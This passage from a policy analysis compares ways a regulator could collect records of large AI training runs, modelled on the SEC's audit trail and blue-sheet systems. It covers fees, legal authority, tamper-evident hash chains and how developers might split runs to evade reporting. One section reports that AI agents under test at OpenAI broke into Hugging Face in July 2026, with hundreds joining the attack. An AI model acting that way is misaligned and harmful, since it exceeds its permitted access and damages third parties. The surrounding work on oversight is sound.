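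The comment period runs until 25 January 2027. In August, *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Doherty, 2026) reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027. The federal budget year begins on 1 October, so the first appropriation for the CAT might come only a few months before brokers stop being billed in March 2028. That leaves little room for delay, and Congress often passes its spending laws months late.

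### Who should own a compute repository

Compute has no equivalent of the SROs. The large cloud companies don't belong to an organization that writes binding rules, inspects its members and disciplines them under an agency's supervision. When the SEC adopted Rule 613, it could give the job of creating the audit trail to the SROs, which already had power over most of the firms involved. A compute regulator would have to impose the reporting duty itself and check that operators complied, unless Congress created a new body to do so.

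An industry body would know the technology, and operators might trust it more than they would an agency. The FINRA-style plans for testing AI models suggest that such a body is politically possible. But if the operators governed the repository as the SROs govern the CAT, they would control the records that regulators use to check them. With ten operators and the CAT's voting threshold of 68 percent, a decision would need seven votes, so any four companies could block a new field. Some of them might be training models on their own chips and have good reason to oppose it.

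The CAT's voting rules would also be a bad model for such a body. Each exchange counts separately, so exchange groups gained votes as they acquired or opened exchanges. A cloud company could multiply its votes the same way by holding each data center in a different subsidiary. If operators had any votes, it would be fairer to give each parent company one vote and no veto over what the regulator collects.

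A government agency is therefore the better owner. It can compel reports from every domestic operator, and it doesn't sell computing power or train commercial models. The Commerce Department is an obvious candidate because it administers export controls on AI chips and handled the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110. However, it also promotes American business, so its leaders could face pressure to be lenient with companies they are trying to help.

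The agency could hire a contractor to run the system without giving up ownership. The contract should state that the agency owns the data and can transfer the software to someone else, since the CAT's change of processor in 2019 shows that a contractor may need replacing. FINRA raises a problem with shared ownership. Any SRO can receive a demand for CAT data from another government body or from a party in a lawsuit, so several organizations may have to decide how to respond. With one owner, all these demands would go to one office.

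Hosting is a greater concern for compute records than for the CAT, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Amazon doesn't compete with the brokers whose orders it stores, but if it hosted compute records, other cloud companies would have records of their largest customers on a competitor's machines. Encryption and audits could reduce the risk, but a repository that held only job events would be small enough for an agency to keep on its own computers.

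Operators should still be able to comment on the design. FINRA suggests a committee of SROs, brokers and others that would advise the CAT's future contractor on technical matters. A similar committee for compute could warn the regulator against writing a rule that assumes billing and scheduling systems share a job number when they don't. The committee would not need access to the records or a vote on the budget.

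### Paying for a compute repository

Suppose a compute repository costs $20 million a year, including staff and security. Congress could pay for it from general taxes, or it could charge operators a registration or license fee, a fee for each chip, or a fee for each hour of use. Licensing would also require operators to get the government's permission to run a large cluster, which is much more intrusive than record-keeping and unnecessary for raising money, since simple registration would be enough.

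The table compares three charges, using the earlier assumptions of 105 operators and 10 million AI chips. It also assumes the average chip is in use 60 percent of the time. The small operator has 10,000 chips in use 90 percent of the time, and the large one has 2 million in use 50 percent of the time.

| Charge | Rate | Small operator | Large operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal registration fee | $190,000 a year | $190,000 | $190,000 |
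| Fee per chip | $2 a year | $20,000 | $4 million |
| Fee per chip-hour of use | $0.00038 | $30,000 | $3.3 million |

An equal fee is easy to collect, but it would cost the small operator $19 per chip and the large one less than 10 cents. It would also give companies near the reporting threshold a reason to stay below it, where the regulator would see less of what they do.

A fee on use would be tied to the activity that the repository records and would be too small to discourage it. The 90-day job on 50,000 chips uses 108 million chip-hours, which would cost $216 million to rent at $2 an hour. The fee would be about $41,000. But the regulator would have to calculate the fee from the operators' own job records, and every dispute over whether a paused job counted would affect how much an operator owed. Revenue would also fall whenever demand for computing fell.

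The fee per chip avoids most of these problems. The regulator would not need to measure use, because it could compare the number of chips an operator declares with the manufacturers' sales records. Two dollars a year is trivial for a chip that costs $40,000. Owners of old or idle chips would pay as much per chip as owners of busy ones, which is slightly unfair but hardly matters at this price.

If a few companies own most of the chips, any of these fees except the equal fee would make the regulator dependent on them. An operator with 30 percent of the chips would owe $6 million of the $20 million. If it refused to pay while it challenged the fee in court, the regulator might have to lay off staff during an inquiry into that company. The CAT got through an interruption in fees because CAT LLC had a large reserve.

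The safest arrangement would resemble section 31. Congress would appropriate the money each year, and the agency would collect a fee per chip to repay the Treasury. A late payment would then delay the Treasury's repayment but would not affect the repository's work. The agency should also be allowed to keep a year's costs, which would be only $20 million, in reserve so that a government shutdown would not interrupt reporting.

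### What Congress would have to authorize

A compute regulator needs legal power to require the reports, to charge for them and to spend the money it collects. An agency may have one of these powers without the others.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A regulator that relied on an old law about industrial supplies or trade to require reports of computing jobs would therefore risk having a court reject its reading. A new statute should identify who must report, including companies that train on their own chips, and let the agency change the reporting threshold within set limits.

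An agency would need separate authority from Congress to charge fees for the repository. A general federal law lets agencies charge for services, but in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) the Supreme Court read it to cover the value that a company receives, not the cost of regulating the company for the public's benefit. A cloud company gets little from reporting its customers' computing jobs, so an agency would struggle to justify the charge as payment for a service. And unless Congress provides otherwise, money that an agency collects generally goes to the Treasury, and the agency can't spend it.

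Congress has wide latitude in how it funds the repository. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld agency funding that does not need a new vote each year. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld charges on telephone companies, which a private company helps to administer, in part because the commission kept control of the decisions. A compute law could use either arrangement if annual appropriations seemed too unreliable.

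A standing source of funding would protect the repository from shutdowns but would also remove the yearly review that FIA PTG and SIFMA want for the CAT. Congress could require the agency to publish its budget before each year begins and let the funding expire after, say, five years unless lawmakers renewed it. By then the agency should be able to report how many inquiries had started with a search of the records.

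## Leaving records with operators and requesting them

A regulator without the money or authority for a central store could require operators to keep job records themselves and produce them on request. US securities regulators worked this way for decades before the CAT, and they still do for much of what the CAT doesn't hold. Brokers have generally answered the regulators' requests, but several of the largest sent wrong data for years before anyone noticed.

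### Electronic blue sheets

The SEC adopted Rule 17a-25 in 2001 to give EBS, the blue-sheet system, a firmer legal basis. According to the SEC, its staff or FINRA usually request trade records through an online portal that FINRA maintains. They ask the broker for all trades in a security over a certain period, and the broker has ten business days to send the records in a standard format.

For each trade, the reply gives the security, date, price, quantity, account number and venue, and whether it was a purchase, a sale or a short sale. If the trade was for a customer, the broker adds the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, the date the account opened, and the branch and representative that handled it. The reply covers only completed trades, so it leaves out quotes, unfilled orders and any record of how an order was routed, changed or cancelled.

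Regulators can also use blue sheets to get records that the CAT lacks. These requests can identify the customers behind bond trades, which the CAT doesn't cover. Brokers must keep many of the underlying records for six years, longer than the CAT now has to keep its data.

Regulators still have to decide which brokers to ask for records. For shares, they can use a daily report from the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which settles trades between brokers. The report shows how much of each security every clearing firm handled. The SEC describes such reports as a starting point for narrowing down whom to contact. A compute regulator could similarly use periodic totals from each operator to decide which ones to ask.

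### Years of wrong answers

Regulators have penalized many brokers for faulty replies. The SEC (2016) fined Citigroup $7 million, its largest blue-sheet penalty at the time, and the SEC (2023) fined Goldman Sachs $6 million. In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Wedbush Securities Inc* (2015), a hearing panel fined the Los Angeles broker $1 million. The SEC's *Wells Fargo and LPL Financial Charged for Submitting Deficient Trading Data* (2024) announced a $900,000 penalty for each firm, and ThinkAdvisor (2024) gives the dates of their errors. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) reports the most recent case, a $1.9 million settlement in June 2026, but does not name the broker.

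| Broker | Period of the errors | Faulty replies | Transactions missing or misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | May 1999 to April 2014 | More than 2,300 | 26,810 |
| Wedbush | April 2012 to December 2013 | 816 | More than 5.6 million |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2012 to October 2022 | More than 22,000 | At least 163 million |
| Wells Fargo | July 2018 to February 2023 | About 11,195 | At least 10.6 million |
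| LPL | July 2018 to May 2021 | At least 3,679 | At least 399,000 |
| Unnamed broker | March 2018 to December 2023 | At least 19,571 | At least 51.8 million |

Hutcheon's *Data (D)Riven* reports that Goldman answered 52,147 SEC requests in that period, so about 43 percent of its replies were deficient. At Wedbush the share was about 16 percent.

Many of the errors were minor. Goldman's software left the transaction type blank for about 100 million trades and gave some 2.4 million execution times in Central instead of Eastern Time. In the 2026 case, the transaction type was missing or wrong for more than 48 million of the 51.8 million transactions, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With SEC Over Faulty Trading-Data Reports*. But the broker also failed to report about 2.5 million trades. An investigator can see a blank field and ask about it, but can't tell from the reply that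 a trade is missing, and that trade could be the one that connects a suspect to a tip.

Wedbush's case shows how a firm's replies can leave out a whole group of customers. Some of its clients sent orders directly to the markets under Wedbush's identifier, so other traders saw only Wedbush's name. The firm kept these clients' trades in a separate database, and its staff copied them into each reply by hand. From April to October 2012, the replies contained no trades for three such clients. The staff's 31 pages of instructions for preparing replies did not include a step for checking the result. The panel concluded that simple spot checks would have revealed many of the problems.

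The wrong data sometimes came from outside the broker. OZ Management, an investment firm, paid $4.25 million in 2015 after it gave four of its brokers inaccurate trade data for nearly six years. A cloud company would face the same risk with any field its customer fills in, such as a job's number format or stated purpose.

### How the errors came to light

In September 2012, a FINRA investigator noticed that a reply Wedbush had sent in June omitted one client's trades. Wedbush investigated and found two more clients missing. It later claimed credit for reporting most of its problems itself, but the panel found that FINRA's inquiries had prompted most of the discoveries. The corrected replies for these clients arrived 4 to 12 months after the originals. A FINRA analyst testified that such a delay can make the information useless to an investigation.

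Goldman found its errors through an internal review that started in 2018, more than five years after the errors began. It reported 29 of the 43 types of error to the SEC. Wells Fargo reported all but one of about 15, including five that it reported before any regulator had asked, according to NYU's *Wells Fargo Clearing Services, LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement actions. The unnamed broker reported three of seven. Citigroup waited nine months after discovering its coding error before telling the SEC or starting to produce the missing data.

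The SEC seems to reward firms that report their own errors. Wells Fargo paid the same penalty as LPL although its errors affected about 27 times as many transactions, and the SEC said the amount reflected Wells Fargo's self-reporting. A compute regulator should also reward self-reporting, since an operator is often the only party able to find its own mistakes.

All these cases involve errors that somebody eventually found, so they can't show how many remain. The SEC attributed five years of faulty replies from another broker, SG Americas, largely to coding errors that nobody had detected. None of the penalties in the table was for deliberate concealment, which would presumably be harder to catch.

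Routine reporting does not prevent bad data either. In June 2026, FINRA fined a firm $1.1 million for failings that included reporting about 2.1 billion CAT events inaccurately and never reporting another 169 million. However, the CAT can compare many reports with another firm's version and return errors within days, whereas the output of blue-sheet software gets no such check unless the regulator has another source for the same trades.

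A compute regulator could test a company's responses by requesting records whose contents it already partly knows. Suppose a government laboratory rents 1,000 chips from a cloud company for a week. A month later, the regulator asks the company for all jobs above a certain size in that week. If the laboratory's job is missing, the company's search is faulty. The test would cost about $336,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or nothing extra if the laboratory needed the chips anyway. It would not catch a company that hid only certain customers' jobs.

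### Registering large traders

The SEC's large-trader rule, Rule 13h-1, leaves trading records with brokers but identifies each large trader by a single number across all of them. Anyone whose trades in listed shares and options reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register with the SEC. The SEC then issues an identification number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. To reconstruct the trader's activity, SEC staff request the records from those brokers through the blue-sheet system, which has extra fields for the trader's number and the time of each trade.

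Traders have to count their own trades because no single broker can. If a fund trades 1.2 million shares through each of two brokers in one day, its total is 2.4 million, but each broker sees only half. To be protected from liability for missing an unregistered large trader, brokers must have procedures for spotting such traders, but they need to consider only the trades they handle.

The Financial Information Forum calls this monitoring ineffective for that reason. It suggested that the SEC search the CAT for customer codes with trading above the limits but no large-trader number. This search became harder in March 2026, when the SEC let the SROs remove large-trader numbers from the CAT to save money. The SEC has since asked whether it could still find unregistered traders this way, and whether to raise the daily limits to 10 million shares or $100 million.

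For compute, the law could require any company that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a year to register once for an identifier and give it to every operator it rents from. Operators would put that identifier in the customer field of their job records. A developer that used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of two operators in a year would have to register, even though neither operator alone would see it pass the limit. The regulator would then know which companies to ask about and could use a single identifier to request a company's records from all operators.

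Such a register would be cheap and would reveal little, because it would list companies rather than jobs. However, it would depend on developers to register themselves. If the developer in this example did not, neither cloud company would have reason to report it. Registration would therefore work best if operators also routinely reported some totals.

### How the CAT and blue sheets depend on each other

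The SEC once expected the CAT to replace most of the blue-sheet system. In 2016 it told its staff to propose, within six months, how to eliminate the overlapping parts once CAT data were good enough, and it estimated that double reporting would last up to two and a half years. Ten years later, brokers still support both systems. The CAT contains orders but, for the security reasons described earlier, not customers' names, which brokers hold.

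The CAT and the blue-sheet system are hard to use together. An analyst who finds suspicious trading in the CAT can use the customer's code, the CCID, to list the accounts involved. Each account appears under a code that its broker chose, called a Firm Designated ID (FDID). But blue sheets contain neither code, and brokers never learn the CCID. The analyst therefore has to ask each broker manually, often by email, who owns the accounts with those FDIDs. A blue-sheet request for the same security would return every customer who traded it in the period, and the analyst would have to find the right one by matching times, prices and quantities.

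Two industry groups have proposed a system that would look up only the customers a regulator asks about. The Financial Information Forum wants FINRA to run it. Each reply would go to the regulator that asked and be deleted when the investigation ends. Under SIFMA's proposal, requests would go through the CAT's operator, and encrypted replies would return to the CAT's secure environment. The Forum's version seems safer, because SIFMA's would gradually put some customers' names back in the CAT just after the SEC had removed them. By March 2026 FINRA was considering how to build such a system.

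The SEC has asked whether brokers could automate their replies. Automation would save time, but it would also make it easy to request thousands of names at once. Limiting the number of customers per request, or requiring a second official to approve large requests, would preserve some of the restraint that manual replies now unintentionally provide.

A compute regulator that splits its records between a central store and operators should require operators to include the store's identifiers in their own records, and its standard request should accept those identifiers. This takes almost no work if done from the start. Blue sheets lack FDIDs, and adding them now would mean changing software at every broker that answers blue sheet requests.

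### What the law lets regulators request about compute

Few laws give regulators access to records of computing, and most of them apply to developers of AI models. The table compares the main measures. A company that develops models on its own chips is both a developer and a compute operator, but these laws generally apply to it as a developer.

| Measure | Who has the duty | What the regulator would receive | Status |
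|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Cloud companies | Reports of foreign customers' training of certain large models | Apparently never made final |
| US Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | Developers and owners of large clusters | Quarterly notices of large training runs and clusters | Apparently never made final |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Reports of serious safety incidents, summaries of some risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
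| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers | Technical documentation on request, including training compute | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

The January 2024 proposal came closest to giving US cloud companies the role that brokers have in the blue-sheet system. The companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting duty relied on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identity checks relied on a separate order from January 2021, so the department could probably still adopt them.

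The September 2024 proposal covered companies that planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations within six months, or that owned a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. They would have notified the department every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The 90-day run in the earlier example uses 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the 50,000-chip cluster it runs on has a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in the 16-bit format, only half the cluster threshold. The developer would have had to report the run, but a separate company that owned the cluster might not have had to report anything.

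Federal agencies can still demand some records under general powers. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of an offense. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic about their cloud and AI partnerships. But such an order can reach only records that exist, so the agency couldn't get scheduling logs that a cloud company had deleted after 90 days.

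California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York's law is similar, and developers must register with the state from November 2026. Neither law requires a cloud company to keep a record of its customers' jobs. Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure on advanced AI, but a regulator should confirm its final terms and status before relying on it.

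California nearly adopted such a duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Operators would also have had to log the customer's access, keep records of their own compliance for seven years, and give those records to the state's attorney general on request. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its successor, SB 53, left these provisions out.

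The EU law gives regulators the strongest right to ask about compute. Developers must state in their technical documentation how much computation, time and energy training took. The European Commission can request this documentation and, if the answer is incorrect or incomplete, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparison, Goldman's $6 million penalty came to about 4 cents per misreported transaction.

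But the Commission would still get the developer's own account of a finished total. The AI Act does not require a company that only rents out chips to keep matching job records. Separate EU rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use each year, which could support a rough check on a whole site but not on one customer's run. To build a system like EBS for compute, either the EU or the United States would need a new rule requiring operators to create job records, keep them for a fixed period and produce them in a common format.

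### Proving that nobody changed a record

If operators hold the records, a regulator needs some assurance that the operators haven't rewritten them after learning of an investigation. Cryptography can provide this with little computation. A hash function turns any file into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one, and finding two files with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

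An operator can use fingerprints to chain its records together. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the records in order, and let *H* be the hash function. The operator computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*r*ᵢ))

so that each link *h*ᵢ combines the previous link with the fingerprint of the new record. Suppose the second record of the day states that a job used 50,000 chips, and the operator later changes it to 5,000. The second link changes, so the third link changes as well, and so does every link after it, including the last one of the day.

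The chain alone proves little, because the operator could alter the record and recompute all the links. The operator must also store a copy of the last link somewhere it doesn't control. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed this kind of time-stamping for digital documents in 1991, and a company that used their method later printed a fingerprint every week in the *New York Times*. A compute operator could send its last link to the regulator every evening. With the common 32-byte fingerprint, 105 operators would together send about 1.2 megabytes a year, and the regulator could learn nothing about any job from the fingerprints.

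When the regulator later requests a day's log, it recomputes the chain and compares the result with the link it received that evening. If they match, nobody has changed, removed or inserted a record since then. The operator can correct a mistake by adding a new record that refers to the old one. That would be an improvement on Slurm, the scheduler described earlier, which lets administrators edit some fields.

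The same check works if the regulator is entitled to see only one customer's jobs. The operator sends those records in full, and for every other record it sends only the fingerprint *H*(*r*ᵢ), which is all the formula uses. A short record might be easy to guess, so the operator should add a random number to each record before computing its fingerprint. For very long logs, a branching structure called a Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. With 10,000 records a day, the operator could prove that one of them was in the log by sending about 14 fingerprints.

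A chained log could have exposed some of the failures at Citigroup, whose software dropped trades while preparing replies. If the full trading records had been chained, a regulator that received a complete day's log would have found that the links didn't match. An operator that sends only selected records can still leave out a relevant one by treating it as another customer's. But the regulator would see how many records the operator withheld and could ask an auditor to inspect them.

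A chain cannot show that the original log was complete or true. If an operator never enters a job, the remaining records still form a valid chain. If it enters 5,000 chips instead of 50,000 on the first day, the chain preserves the false number. Operators can also falsify a record at any time before they lodge that day's link. This matters less for a 90-day run, because they would have to decide to cheat before they knew that anyone would ask for the records.

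One remedy is to make operators account for all their chips. An operator with 50,000 chips has 1.2 million chip-hours a day, and a regulator could require it to log each one as spent on a specific job, repairs or idle time. To hide a run on 20,000 chips, the operator would have to record 480,000 false chip-hours each day. Outside evidence of power use could contradict those entries, because 20,000 working chips at 1.5 kilowatts each draw 30 megawatts, far more than idle ones should. The operator could still lie about which job the chips were doing, or leave out chips that the regulator didn't know it owned.

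### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The outside investigations that followed are a useful test of company-held records, though these records were much more detailed than job records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also published a report.

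METR reported on the agents' behavior and reasoning. It counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. It could hardly have produced these figures without extensive records from OpenAI, which ran the agents. A job record would have shown only that an evaluation was using certain chips at certain times.

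This is good evidence that a company's own logs can support a detailed reconstruction within weeks. The final report on the flash crash, which involved many more firms, took nearly five months. But METR and Redwood had no legal right to the records, so they depended on what OpenAI was willing to provide, and METR described its investigation as brief. A regulator with a power like Rule 17a-25 could itself set the scope of the request.

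The investigators also had an advantage that they might lack in a case of unreported training. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. As the victim, Hugging Face would have had its own traces of the intrusion, which could expose gaps in OpenAI's logs. When a company secretly trains a model on its own chips, no victim can raise the alarm or supply a second set of records.

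## Comparing central, operator-held and mixed designs on one training run

METR could rely on one company's logs because it knew which company to ask. If a developer divides a training run among several operators, a regulator may not know which operators to ask, or even that the run exists. A divided run is therefore a harder test of leaving the records with operators.

This example reuses the earlier 90-day run on 50,000 chips, which takes about 1.555 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The law requires a report of any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. To avoid reporting, the developer rents 50,000 chips from each of three operators in turn and moves the partly trained model from one to the next.

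| Operator | Share of the run | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 to 36 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 35% | 37 to midday on 68 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 25% | Midday on 68 to 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

The training run's total compute passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 58, but no single operator provides that much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a run across operators to splitting cash transactions to evade money-laundering rules.

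### The rules in each design

With a central repository, all operators send the regulator each day's job events the next day and a running total for each customer once a week.

Under the records-on-request design, operators keep records of the same events for several years and send them only when the regulator asks. They then have ten business days to reply, as brokers do with blue sheet requests for trading data.

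In the mixed design, operators also keep the detailed records, but they send the regulator the latest fingerprint of their log every evening. Each week, they also send a summary for each customer that has used at least 10²⁵ FLOP with them in the past twelve months. The summary gives the customer's identifier, its parent company, its total FLOP so far, the most chips it used at once, and the dates of its first and last use. The customer has the same identifier at every operator, as large traders do at every broker.

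The next table shows what the regulator learns if everyone reports honestly and the developer rents under one name.

| Day | Central repository | Records on request | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A 50,000-chip job has started at A | Nothing | Only a log fingerprint |
| 8 | The customer has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing | The same total, in A's first summary |
| 38 | The same customer has started a similar job at B | Nothing | Nothing new |
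| 43 | The two operators' combined total is 7.3 × 10²⁵ | Nothing | The same total, with B's first summary |
| 64 | The total is 1.09 × 10²⁶ | Nothing | The same total |
| 92 | The total is 1.56 × 10²⁶ | Nothing | The same total |
| 134 | Nothing new | The full total, if a tip on day 120 led the regulator to ask every operator | Nothing new |

### From the first record to an inquiry

A regulator with a central repository does not need to suspect the customer beforehand. On day 38 the system can alert the regulator that a customer's 50,000-chip job ended at one operator just before a similar job began at another. If the developer reports its checkpoints honestly, the regulator can also see from the records that the second job started from the file the first one saved. At the current rate the total will pass 10²⁶ FLOP on day 58, so the regulator has about 20 days' warning. To confirm that the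 jobs belong to one run, it still has to ask operators A and B for detailed logs, which should arrive by about day 52.

When operators hold the records and supply them on request, the regulator learns nothing until it has a reason to ask. In the table, a former employee of the developer contacts the regulator on day 120 and names Operator A. If the regulator asks only A, it gets an accurate total of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and may conclude that the run was legal. To find the rest of the run's compute, it has to ask all 105 operators in the earlier example about this customer. A tip during the run would be of limited use because a request covers only past activity. On day 30, only A would have anything to report, so the regulator would have to keep repeating its request to every operator.

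In the mixed design, the regulator gets its first sign of a divided run on day 43, five days later than with a central repository. If it immediately asks A and B for details, it should have them by about day 57, just before the total passes the legal limit. It can check A's log against the 36 fingerprints that A lodged during its part of the run. Both designs use weekly totals, so in both the regulator confirms on day 64 that the total is above 10²⁶ FLOP.

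The regulator could act sooner if it also looked at the rate of use, as *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests. A's first summary, on day 8, shows a customer using about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The regulator could then ask the developer about its plans, although many customers with high rates will be running inference services.

The developer could also use all three operators at once, with 20,000, 17,500 and 12,500 chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods make this easier because the sites need to exchange results less often. INTELLECT-1's developers, for example, trained the model over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes. According to the paper, patterns in network traffic might reveal a parallel run, but detection would probably be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Weekly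 summaries would share enough information to find this run. All three operators would have reported the customer by day 29, and their combined rate would again point to day 58.

### Omitted records and extra companies

If Operator B leaves out the developer's jobs, the other two still report 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above the limit. But the regulator learns this only on day 92, after the run has ended, and such a small excess is weak evidence of a violation when the estimates are uncertain. If Operator A leaves out the jobs instead, B and C together report 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer appears to have obeyed the law.

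When B omits its part, the remaining records might still show that C's first job loaded a checkpoint that no reported job saved. A central repository could detect this automatically, while in the other designs the regulator would have to find it in C's detailed records. A developer working with B could also hide the gap by reporting a false checkpoint fingerprint.

The designs differ more in when B has to decide to cheat. With a central repository, B must omit the job's start from the events it sends on day 38. In the mixed design, it must leave the job out of its log by the evening of day 37, because a log altered later would not match the fingerprint. With records on request, B can wait until the regulator asks about the developer and then decide what to remove. A regulator could largely prevent this by requiring fingerprints in that design too, at almost no cost.

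Suppose instead that the operators are honest but the developer rents through three companies, one for each operator. If the operators don't discover the common parent, the records show three customers, each below the limit. In the central design, an analyst could still search for large jobs that begin just after others end. In the mixed design, the analyst could do a rougher version of this search using the dates and chip counts in the summaries. In the operator-held design, a request for one company's records would reveal nothing about the other two.

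The developer could avoid the summaries completely by using seven companies. If each company rented a seventh of the chips at every operator, its largest account would reach 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A central repository would still contain the jobs, and an analyst might notice seven companies starting similar ones on the same day, but no automatic total would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

US states had this problem when they tracked sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine. Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production* describes a statewide system, introduced in 2012, that blocked sales to anyone who had reached a limit of 9 grams a month. Methamphetamine producers recruited other people to buy for them. Police seized 1,811 laboratories in 2012 and 1,485 in the first ten months of 2013, almost the same monthly rate. The Office of Justice Programs says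 in its abstract of a federal report on such systems that tracking had little effect on the use of recruited buyers.

Recruiting companies to rent AI chips should be harder than recruiting shoppers. At $2 per chip-hour, each of the seven companies would spend about $31 million, and an operator required to check its customers could ask where a new company got that much money. Identity checks by operators would therefore do more against this kind of evasion than centralizing the records.

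If one of the three operators were abroad, the regulator normally couldn't compel it to provide its records under any of the designs. FSB (2016), a report by the Financial Stability Board, found that legal barriers still limited financial authorities' access to comparable data on derivatives.

### Setting the summary threshold

A lower summary threshold makes evasion harder but produces more reports. The next table assumes that 50 accounts use more than 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and that the number of accounts above the threshold rises tenfold each time the threshold falls tenfold. An account here means one customer's use of one operator. Nobody has published the real distribution, but the assumed one roughly fits the earlier assumption of 10 million chips in use 60 percent of the time.

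| Summary threshold (FLOP) | Accounts above it | Weekly summaries per year | Part of the example run missed | Operators needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 50 | 2,600 | All of it | 2 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5,200 | Operator C's 25% | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 500 | 26,000 | None | 7 |
| 10²⁴ | 5,000 | 260,000 | None | 57 |
| 10²³ | 50,000 | 2.6 million | None | 557 |

The last column assumes a developer that knows the rules and rents under one name. It uses just under 10²⁶ FLOP at one operator, which is legal, and spreads the remaining 5.6 × 10²⁵ over accounts that are each too small to require a summary. If the summary threshold is 10²⁵, this takes six more operators. The regulator could raise the number of operators the developer needs from 7 to 12 by asking every operator about any customer whose visible total passes 5 × 10²⁵.

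A threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would catch the example run, since A and B alone provide 1.17 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the regulator would catch it on day 71 instead of day 64, and a run split slightly more evenly among the operators could avoid detection. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would not make the first warning earlier, because B's first weekly summary would still arrive on day 43.

The best starting point is therefore about 10²⁵. The regulator could lower it if developers learned to spread runs efficiently over many operators, but should not do so often. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, studied the cost of reporting trades under three EU laws. Its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) found that the main reporting firms spend roughly as much on adapting to rule changes as on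 running their reporting systems.

### An incident at one operator

On day 50, an intruder takes over a university's account at Operator B and runs a job on 2,000 chips for three days. The university notices on day 61, when it finds an unexpected $288,000 charge on its bill, and the regulator asks B what happened.

The job used only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the mixed design would have produced no summary of it. A central repository would have received a start record on day 51, but the record would have listed it as an ordinary job by a known customer. In all three designs, the regulator would therefore have to ask B for its login records and network logs, and ten business days would be too long to wait for them. The law should allow the regulator to demand delivery of incident records within, say, 72 hours.

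Here the mixed design is the most useful, because the intruder may have edited the logs to hide the break-in and B may want to hide its negligence. If B includes login records in its daily fingerprints, the regulator can detect any change made after that day. Records on request are almost as useful and cost less. A central repository adds little beyond a second copy of the job's times. Even if the intruder attacked other operators, the regulator would do better to send all of them the intruder's network addresses and ask them to search their logs.

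### Evidence from other regulatory repositories

Financial regulators have compared similar designs for derivatives that companies trade privately, such as swaps. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all these contracts to trade repositories. By 2014 companies had opened or announced 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions, and no authority could see the whole market. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, studied how to combine the data.

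The consultation version of the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) describes three options. A central database could collect copies of the records. A central index could show where each record is and retrieve it when an authority needs it. Or authorities could continue to collect raw data from each repository and combine it themselves. In its final report, the FSB (2014) judged the database and the index "highly preferable" to separate collection, which could meet only part of the authorities' needs.

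The mixed design is close to the FSB's index, since the regulator can use the summaries to find which operators have relevant records. The study therefore supports both a central repository and the mixed design over records on request, at least for questions that involve many operators. It also helps explain why the ranking changes for an incident. The FSB noted that authorities can supervise one firm with data from the few repositories that firm uses, but need data from nearly all repositories to assess risks to the whole financial system.

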